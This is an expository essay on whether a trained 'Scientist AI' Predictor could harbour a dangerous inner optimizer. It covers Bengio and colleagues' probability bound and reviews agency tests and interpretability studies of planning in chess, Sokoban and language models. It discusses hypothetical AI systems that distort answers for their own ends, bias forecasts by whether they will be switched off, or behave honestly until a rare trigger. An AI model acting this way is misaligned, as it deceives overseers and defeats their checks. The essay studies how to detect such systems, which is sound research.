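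The opposing view was that a Bayesian reasoner is safe because it tracks a huge number of hypotheses and checks how each one performs. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, makes small changes to one network and ends with whichever good performer is easiest to reach. Safety then depends on that one network being honest. The defender found it hard to believe that such a narrow search could produce a system capable of science, which requires comparing many hypotheses. The reply was that gradient descent needn't do science itself to produce a system that can, just as evolution produced generally intelligent predictors without being one.

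The two sides were partly talking about different searches. The defender's argument is about how well a trained network reasons, which may involve searching over hypotheses. The reply is about how that network was selected by training, which is a search over networks. Both searches have to go well for the Scientist AI, because a network can compare thousands of hypotheses fairly on most questions and still contain an objective that distorts its answers on a few.

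### The LawZero bound

Bengio and colleagues argue that training would very rarely produce a harmful inner optimizer, though they do not rule out inner optimizers altogether. Their argument covers any dangerous Predictor, whether the danger comes from an inner optimizer or from ordinary errors that happen to combine.

Danger is defined relative to a specified harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. These probabilities come from the posterior. Predictors are grouped by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Comparing Predictors with similar loss separates whether training makes them accurate from whether it makes them dangerous.

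Two quantities determine the bound. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any loss level before training, when the network's weights are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply this fraction within a loss level. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous at each loss level, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common there, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. This bound holds because the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C* × *R* at each level, and the probabilities of the levels add up to 1.

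The proof is simple, so the argument depends on whether *C* × *R* is small. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses the game of Go to illustrate why *R* might be small. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a player needs a hundred such moves to win. Random play then succeeds with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio proposed using the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 664 bits, as a measure of agency. On this measure, predictors that achieve a difficult goal more reliably make up a smaller share of all possible predictors.

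Random networks that play Go extremely well are rare, but training that rewards winning still produces them. So the rarity of dangerous Predictors among random networks doesn't by itself prevent training from producing one. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because consequence invariance prevents training from rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training can still favour a dangerous Predictor by accident if that Predictor shares some useful feature with accurate ones.

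They also give an example closer to the intended use. A Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harmful event is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. If this harm required the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns with each user, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

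Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure itself depends heavily on independence. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it overlook gradual psychological influence. That Predictor would make all 10,000 errors, so the relevant fraction would be at least 10⁻⁶. Errors with a common cause can look coordinated even when no goal is involved.

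### The geometry behind the claim of rarity

An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with about one dimension per possible query. The errors cause harm only if an unusually large share of the total error lies in the few dimensions that matter for a particular plan, which is rare for a random direction in a space with so many dimensions.

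Suppose 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter. A random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 100. If harm requires 10%, the appendix's formula for a perfectly symmetrical space gives a probability of at most about 10⁻³¹⁴. If 2% is enough, the upper bound is about 3 in a billion. The result therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the errors have to be, and nobody has measured this for a realistic threat.

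The full version bounds the dangerous fraction at one loss level by

exp( *K*ₜ + *K*₀ + log *N* − *d*Ψ ).

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rare as *d* grows, and *N* is the number of error patterns that would lead to the harm. *K*₀ accounts for any bias toward dangerous Predictors from random initialization, and *K*ₜ for any such bias from training up to time *t*. The bound is useful when *d*Ψ is much larger than the other terms combined. Bengio and colleagues expect this because *d* is enormous, whereas *K*ₜ and log *N* should grow only with the number of errors the harm requires.

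They acknowledge that the space may not be symmetrical. A network can vary much more in some directions than in others while keeping its loss low. If the errors that matter for harm lie along the directions that allow more variation, dangerous Predictors will be more common than the symmetrical calculation suggests. In the example, if ordinary Predictors already had 10% of their error in the 100 important dimensions, requiring 10% would exclude hardly any of them.

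### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

The safety case combines proofs with assumptions that the proofs need.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, if a finite *C* exists |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at each loss level | Argued informally, with a calculation for a symmetrical space |
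| Training does not make them much more common | Assumed, with consequence invariance as the main reason |
| Guarded use of the exact posterior stays within the harm limit | Assumed, or checked for each use |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on queries in use | Assumed |

Requiring *C* to be finite is a weak condition. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is a trillion, the theorem guarantees only that the probability is at most 1. A useful guarantee needs numerical limits on both *R* and *C*, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

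Measuring *R* by sampling would also be very difficult. Almost every randomly initialized network has a high loss, so random sampling would practically never find one as accurate as a trained Predictor. Yet the theorem depends on what fraction of those rare, accurate random networks would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics that might help explore low-loss networks. They also suggest that red teams, groups that deliberately look for failures, search for dangerous Predictors at the loss levels where training ends up. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but a failed search would not establish it.

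The assumption about the exact posterior is needed because the guardrail evaluates releases one at a time, and many answers that each add a little risk could together create a large one. A developer might divide a total risk budget among the answers, but would then have to show how the risks combine.

Readers who reject the assumption about *C* can still use a simpler result. If the Predictor keeps getting closer to the posterior, the safety of the guarded system should approach that of a system using the exact posterior. This result doesn't require dangerous Predictors to be rare at each loss level, but it does require the Predictor to be accurate on the queries that matter. It gives no assurance if training stops before the Predictor is close enough to the posterior.

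### If prediction and planning share machinery

A Predictor that can forecast chess masters, engineers and criminals may contain general machinery for planning. An inner optimizer could use the same machinery, which would weaken the argument from rarity.

Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes 1,000 bits to specify a good planner and another 30 to connect it to the Predictor's answers about harm. The probability that a random network would have all of this by chance is about 10⁻³¹⁰. But if no Predictor can reach a certain loss level without a good planner, every Predictor at that level already has one, and only the 30 bits for the connection are left to chance. The dangerous fraction of those Predictors is then about one in a billion. The probability that a Predictor is dangerous therefore depends heavily on whether accuracy already requires most of what a dangerous optimizer needs.

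Training might also make the connection more common, even without any reward for real-world effects. A planner that chooses which computations to run can improve a Predictor's accuracy, so training may strengthen the links between planning and the rest of the network. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental correlations in *C* and *K*ₜ, but they don't discuss shared planning machinery. Their expectation that *K*ₜ stays small would need separate support in this case.

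Shared weights also make it doubtful that the number of queries is the right number of dimensions, because one change to a network's weights can alter thousands of answers together. A harmful pattern that looks like 10,000 coincidences in the space of answers may be a single, fairly simple change inside the network.

The sharing also has a benefit, because a change that affects thousands of answers will often affect some that training checks, and the resulting errors will raise the loss. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety-relevant queries a minimum total weight. They also argue that a false harm estimate reached through explicit reasoning would be hard to keep consistent with the probabilities of the latent statements it relies on. An inner optimizer would have to either show signs of agency in its explanations or maintain a coherent set of false predictions.

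Neither check would reliably catch errors confined to queries that training almost never includes. Suppose a Predictor reports a harm probability of 0 instead of 0.9 on one training query in a million and is otherwise perfect. Its average squared difference from the posterior is less than one millionth, which ordinary approximation error could easily hide. The minimum weight applies to safety-relevant queries as a group, so it may give little weight to the particular queries an inner optimizer would exploit. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network may hold information it can't express in statements, and the Explainer would not reveal that information.

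They propose a test relevant to the question of shared machinery. Researchers could take Predictors with the same loss, use a measurable proxy to label some as dangerous, and check whether features that training responds to, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predict the label. If they do, training could be making dangerous Predictors more common even if no one rewarded harm. To test for shared planning machinery, researchers could check whether Predictors that are better at forecasting planners also make more of the errors that would let a harmful plan through.

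## What tests and experiments show about trained networks

Researchers need a way to recognize dangerous Predictors before they can find out whether training favours them. Looking for an internal search isn't enough, because harmless programs can also search, and a dangerous system such as a guided missile may not. Several groups have proposed tests based on a system's behaviour, regardless of its algorithm. Others have looked inside trained networks and altered parts of them to learn which computations affect the output.

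### Changing what an answer causes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left.

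Further interventions reveal the mouse's goal. If it gets cheese regardless of where it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to the location of the cheese as well. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such interventions correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals, provided that the agents respond optimally and a few other assumptions hold.

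The same idea can be used to test a forecaster. The earlier case of technicians who start acting against a program's answers was an informal version of this test. An experimenter asks about something already settled, such as which part of a machine broke last night, and varies only what the answer will cause. Technicians might replace the part the program names, replace a different one, or switch the program off if it favours part B. An honest program that gives part B a probability of 0.55 will output 0.55 every time.

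The description of the consequences must not carry information about the fault. If the program's input states that naming A will shut down the factory, the program might reasonably infer that the operators are worried about A and raise A's probability, even without any preference about the shutdown. Experimenters can avoid this by assigning the consequences at random and stating in the input that they did so.

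The test works differently when announcing a forecast changes the probability of the event. In the first bank example, announcing *q* made the true probability of a run 0.1 + 0.8*q*, and the honest forecast was 0.5. If calmer depositors lowered the true probability to 0.1 + 0.4*q*, the honest forecast would fall to 0.17. A forecaster that picked the announcement with the lowest expected error could announce 0 in both cases. On this kind of question, an unchanged forecast is therefore a reason to suspect that the forecaster is choosing its announcements to reduce its error.

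A test for agency can also give different results for a trained network and for the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. For the same reason, they generally treat the reinforcement learning process as an agent but not the frozen policy it produces.

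The forecaster test can be run on a frozen network, because a language model can adapt to new consequences without retraining if it reads about them. To test the training process, a developer could train two Predictors on the same data while people react differently to each one's trial answers. If the Predictors differed by more than random variation would explain, the reactions must have affected training, which would violate consequence invariance.

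A forecaster can pass this test and still count as an agent in another respect. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic is scored only on accuracy, but their procedure classifies it as an agent with accuracy as its goal, because its best predictions would change if actions had different effects. The Scientist AI's Predictor, considered together with its training, would probably get the same label. This is not alarming in itself, since "agent" here means only that the predictions adapt to the facts they are supposed to match.

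In the same example, someone who drew a diagram with the critic as the only agent would make a more serious mistake by concluding that the system isn't trying to influence the world, when the actor and critic together plainly are. Testing the Predictor alone could mislead in the same way about a system that acts on its answers.

Replacing real outcomes with predicted ones does not always remove the influence either. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to have a content recommender maximize the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the recommender has no reason to change the user's opinions. If developers fit that model to records of how users reacted to past recommendations, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the predictions, and the recommender will adapt.

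### Judging a system by its behaviour alone

An earlier proposal, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), needs no interventions. It uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one that the system is a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and the other that it is an agent, which approximately maximizes some utility function. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half.

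One experiment compared two explanations for how a triangle moved through a small maze with four coloured balloons. In the device explanation, the triangle could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. In the agent explanation, it was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. After the triangle had run in circles for 25 steps, the agent explanation had a posterior probability of about four in a billion. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device explanation had a probability of about one in a thousand. The agent explanation was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle moved randomly, the device explanation was more probable, at 0.92.

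Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat on the borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. They also point out that AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose moves without a tree search, is much easier to describe as wanting to win at Go than by listing its weights. A goal-based description can therefore be the best one available even for a system that only reacts. Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may classify an accidental success like the rock in the pipe as an agent.

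MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a number. For a utility function *U*, they consider all the policies

π(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × expected *U* given *d* and *s*),

where *d* is the decision, *s* is what the system observes, and β sets how reliably the policy pursues *U*. They choose the β that best predicts the system's actual decisions. The measure is the average log probability that this policy gives to those decisions, minus the log probability that random guessing would give them.

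In one example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores log 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure only shows that the behaviour is not accidental. When the goal is unknown, researchers can search for the utility function that gives the highest score.

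A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The diagnostic program can't affect which part broke last night, so it scores zero for any preference about the fault. But its answer can affect which part the technicians replace, and the measure can mislead when applied to that outcome. Suppose 70% of faults are in part A, 20% in B and 10% in C, the program always names the true fault, and the technicians replace whatever it names. The utility function that best predicts its answers is a mild preference for replacing A, and the program scores 0.30 nats. This is higher than the score of the mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time, even though the program usually names A only because A is usually the part that broke.

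MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was observed, and they suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might separate true goals from spurious ones. They also warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for a suitable preference about its own outputs, so applying the measure to a language model's text would not be very informative. A system may also score low because the chosen variables leave out what it pursues.

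The table applies the three approaches to four invented diagnostic programs, using the fault rates above. In the agent-or-device comparison, the candidate goals are only about which part the technicians replace.

| Program | Does the answer move when only its consequences change? | Better explained as an agent or a device? | Goal-directedness towards the part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the true fault | No | Device | 0.30 |
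| Says whatever will get B replaced | Yes | Undecided | 1.10 |
| Always prints "B" | No | Undecided | 1.10 |
| Names the true fault until a rare opportunity, then gets B replaced | Only if the test includes the opportunity | Device | 0.30 |

A program that aims to get B replaced and one that is stuck on "B" give the same output as long as technicians replace the part named, so telling them apart by their output requires changing how the technicians respond. But no test of ordinary cases reveals a program that waits for an opportunity. Since this is the kind of behaviour that makes inner optimizers worrying, it is a reason to look inside the network.

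### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2024 the clearest evidence of learned planning came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, with the tree search removed. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each square of the board.

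They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and a rook then delivers checkmate. To solve such a puzzle by look-ahead, the network has to consider the rook's move before it chooses the knight's. ("Move" here means a move by one player, so the rook's is the third.)

Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If the output changed a lot, those activations had carried important information.

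Patching the square where the third move would land, in one of the later layers, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The other two squares with large effects were, as expected, the one that differed between the positions and the one where the first move landed. The largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

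Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking this connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones in the network, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They trained a simple probe to predict the third move from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

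This is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which they would require before calling it search. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also reports that this behaviour varies a great deal from one position to another.

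The candidates here are moves, and a move is good because of where it leads, so this is at least part of an action search. But the network learned it by making predictions. It was trained on games in which an earlier version of the engine chose moves with a tree search, and it had to predict how often that search had visited each move. The objective, like a likelihood, scored how well the network matched fixed records. The network apparently learned to look ahead because the search it had to predict looked ahead.

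The Leela results therefore support the concern that accurate prediction and dangerous planning could share mechanisms, but they don't show how easily training would connect those mechanisms to a preference about the network's own effects.

### When the plan does not decide the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the chess experiments on puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They worked out which move the network would choose if each layer were the last, and found that it would often choose the correct move at a middle layer but switch to another move by the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using the earlier study's filters. In 45.6% of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

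The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. The activations still represented the future moves of the winning line, and disturbing them still lowered the probability of the correct move, though somewhat less than in the original study. But in 68.3% of the puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Later layers gave more weight to safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

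Leela has a second output, which forecasts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this forecast was better after the correct move than after the move the network ranked first. A system that chose the move with the best predicted result would have played the correct one. The move output seems instead to combine look-ahead with habits that suit most positions in the training games. Sandmann and colleagues found that the training target would put almost all its weight on the solution, so the target doesn't explain the failure.

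The original finding held up, but a learned algorithm proved a weaker guide to behaviour than it might have seemed. An auditor who found sound Bayesian reasoning inside the Scientist AI's Predictor would still have to check that this reasoning determines the final probability, because a later layer might override it. Similarly, an auditor could not conclude from finding planning machinery that it controls the answers.

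### Plans in Sokoban and in verse

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with and no planning procedure.

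In "Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning", researchers looked for concepts that an agent could use in planning and examined how plans formed in its activations. When they altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation at run time. The learned procedure closely resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once, with many parts running in parallel.

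This is action search in the full sense, because the candidates are ways of moving the boxes, the score depends on solving the puzzle, and the agent carries out the result. Like this agent, iterative predictors can improve with more computation, so finding that extra steps help doesn't show whether a network is refining a belief or a plan. To find that out, researchers have to identify what the steps improve, as Bush and colleagues did by reading and altering the agent's plans.

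*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green".

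The model evidently chose a word to end the line, one that rhymed and made sense, and then wrote towards it. It is harder to tell whether this was a search over hypotheses or over actions. A model that predicts what a poet will write has to infer which rhyme the poet is planning. A model rewarded in training for writing good verse may select the rhyme because of the poem it leads to. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both kinds of training, and the intervention would have the same effect in either case.

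### Preparing for later words

A language model may compute something useful for later words without steering towards them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) compares two explanations of why a model's activations at one token contain information about later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

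One way to test for pre-caching, where a model does computation at one token in order to help with later ones, is to train the model "myopically", so that the computation at each token gets no credit for helping with later tokens. If pre-caching is important, a model trained this way should do noticeably worse. Experiments using this method suggested that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did very little pre-caching, but that the amount was no longer negligible in larger models.

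Later results have not settled how much pre-caching matters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. The researchers trained a linear map on the activations at one position to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then checked which features the map relied on. At every distance, features that owed more to pre-caching contributed less. The researchers regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a linear map only finds information that the network stores in a simple form, so it could miss a more complicated plan.

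*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. On text generated from a formal grammar, the computation before the first output contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also contained a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens, and the amount did not decline steadily with distance as it did on the grammar task. This is plausible, because a wrong first turn is usually harder to recover from than an unexpected word in a sentence.

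Even clear evidence of pre-caching would not show that a model steers the text. In ordinary training, the text is fixed and the model only predicts it, so nothing the model computes at one word can change the next. Suppose 60% of poets who write a certain first line end the second with "rabbit" and 40% with "habit", and that lines ending in "rabbit" are easier to predict. A model might prepare for both endings. If it also raised its probability for "rabbit" to 80%, the text would not become any easier to predict, because the poets have already written it, and the model's average loss would rise by about 0.10 nats per couplet.

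This changes when the model writes its own text and training rewards the result. The early words then influence what comes later, and training rewards the model for that influence. If a developer trains a Predictor on fixed records and then fine-tunes it on users' ratings, the preparation that first served prediction could help it select words for their effects, even though the developer has added no new mechanism.

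### Belief states and learned optimization

Researchers have also found computation that looks like inference. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict sequences from an artificial process with a few hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would keep a probability for each hidden state and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every symbol.

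With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The warning light example has two points, one for the prior (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) and one for the posterior (0.32, 0.55 and 0.14). As symbols arrive, the ideal observer's probabilities move from point to point, and for one of the processes these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in the network's activations using only a linear map. They also found that a network could distinguish two belief states that gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

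Here the hidden states are the only hypotheses, and the network scores them by the likelihood of the symbols. There are so few that it can update the probabilities of all of them at once, as in enumeration, so it does inference without much search. The experiment shows that training on prediction can produce something close to a Bayesian posterior, along with information about the more distant future, in a setting with no actions. There are far too many hypotheses about the real world for this method, so the experiment doesn't show that a large Predictor would search for them well.

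Work on how transformers learn from examples in their input provides a clearer case of learned search. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed how to construct a simplified attention layer that carries out one step of gradient descent, and found that layers trained on regression problems behaved much like it.

For example, suppose the input contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the number that goes with 3. The network could look for a multiplier *w* so that *w* times the first number gives the second. Starting from *w* = 0, a gradient step of size 0.1 on half the total squared error gives *w* = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the answer is 3. Further steps raise *w* to 1.5 and then 1.75, giving answers of 4.5 and 5.25, which approach the correct answer of 6. An attention layer can do the first step because the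 answer after that step is a weighted sum of the second numbers in the pairs.

This is inference search over possible rules, where a rule scores well if it fits the examples in the input. It also nearly meets the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, and a follow-up by von Oswald and colleagues uses their term "mesa-optimization" in its title. But the score doesn't measure anything in the world outside the input. A network can therefore contain a learned optimizer that is no more dangerous than a line-fitting program.

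However, Jenner and colleagues note that many studies of this kind evaluate behaviour rather than mechanism, and different algorithms can give similar answers on simple regression problems. They also list studies of networks that learn to do reinforcement learning from their input. If the input contains actions and rewards instead of pairs of numbers, the search for a rule that fits the data can become a search for actions that earn reward.

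### Looking for the use of consequences

These experiments on networks' internals show that networks can look ahead, prepare, update beliefs and fit rules, but an honest Predictor might need to do all of these. None of the experiments kept the correct answer to a question fixed while changing only what giving that answer would cause. An experiment that combined activation patching with the forecaster test would be more informative.

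Suppose a Predictor reads the same machine log in two runs. In one run, the technicians will replace whichever part it names. In the other, they will switch the Predictor off if it favours part B. Researchers could find the activations that represent this difference and swap them between the runs. The answer to "Will the Predictor still be running tomorrow?" should change, which would confirm they had found the right activations. The probability it gives B when asked "Which part broke last night?" should stay at 0.55. If that probability changed, the network would be basing its answer about a past event partly on the consequences of giving that answer, which can't affect what happened.

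The swap would also help with networks whose behaviour is hidden in ordinary cases, because it could reveal a weak dependence that later layers normally override, much as a forgotten chess move shows up only in the middle layers. It would work less well on a Predictor whose output depends on consequences only after a rare cue. The relevant connection might be inactive in every run the researchers tried, and they would have to guess the cue or find the connection in the weights.
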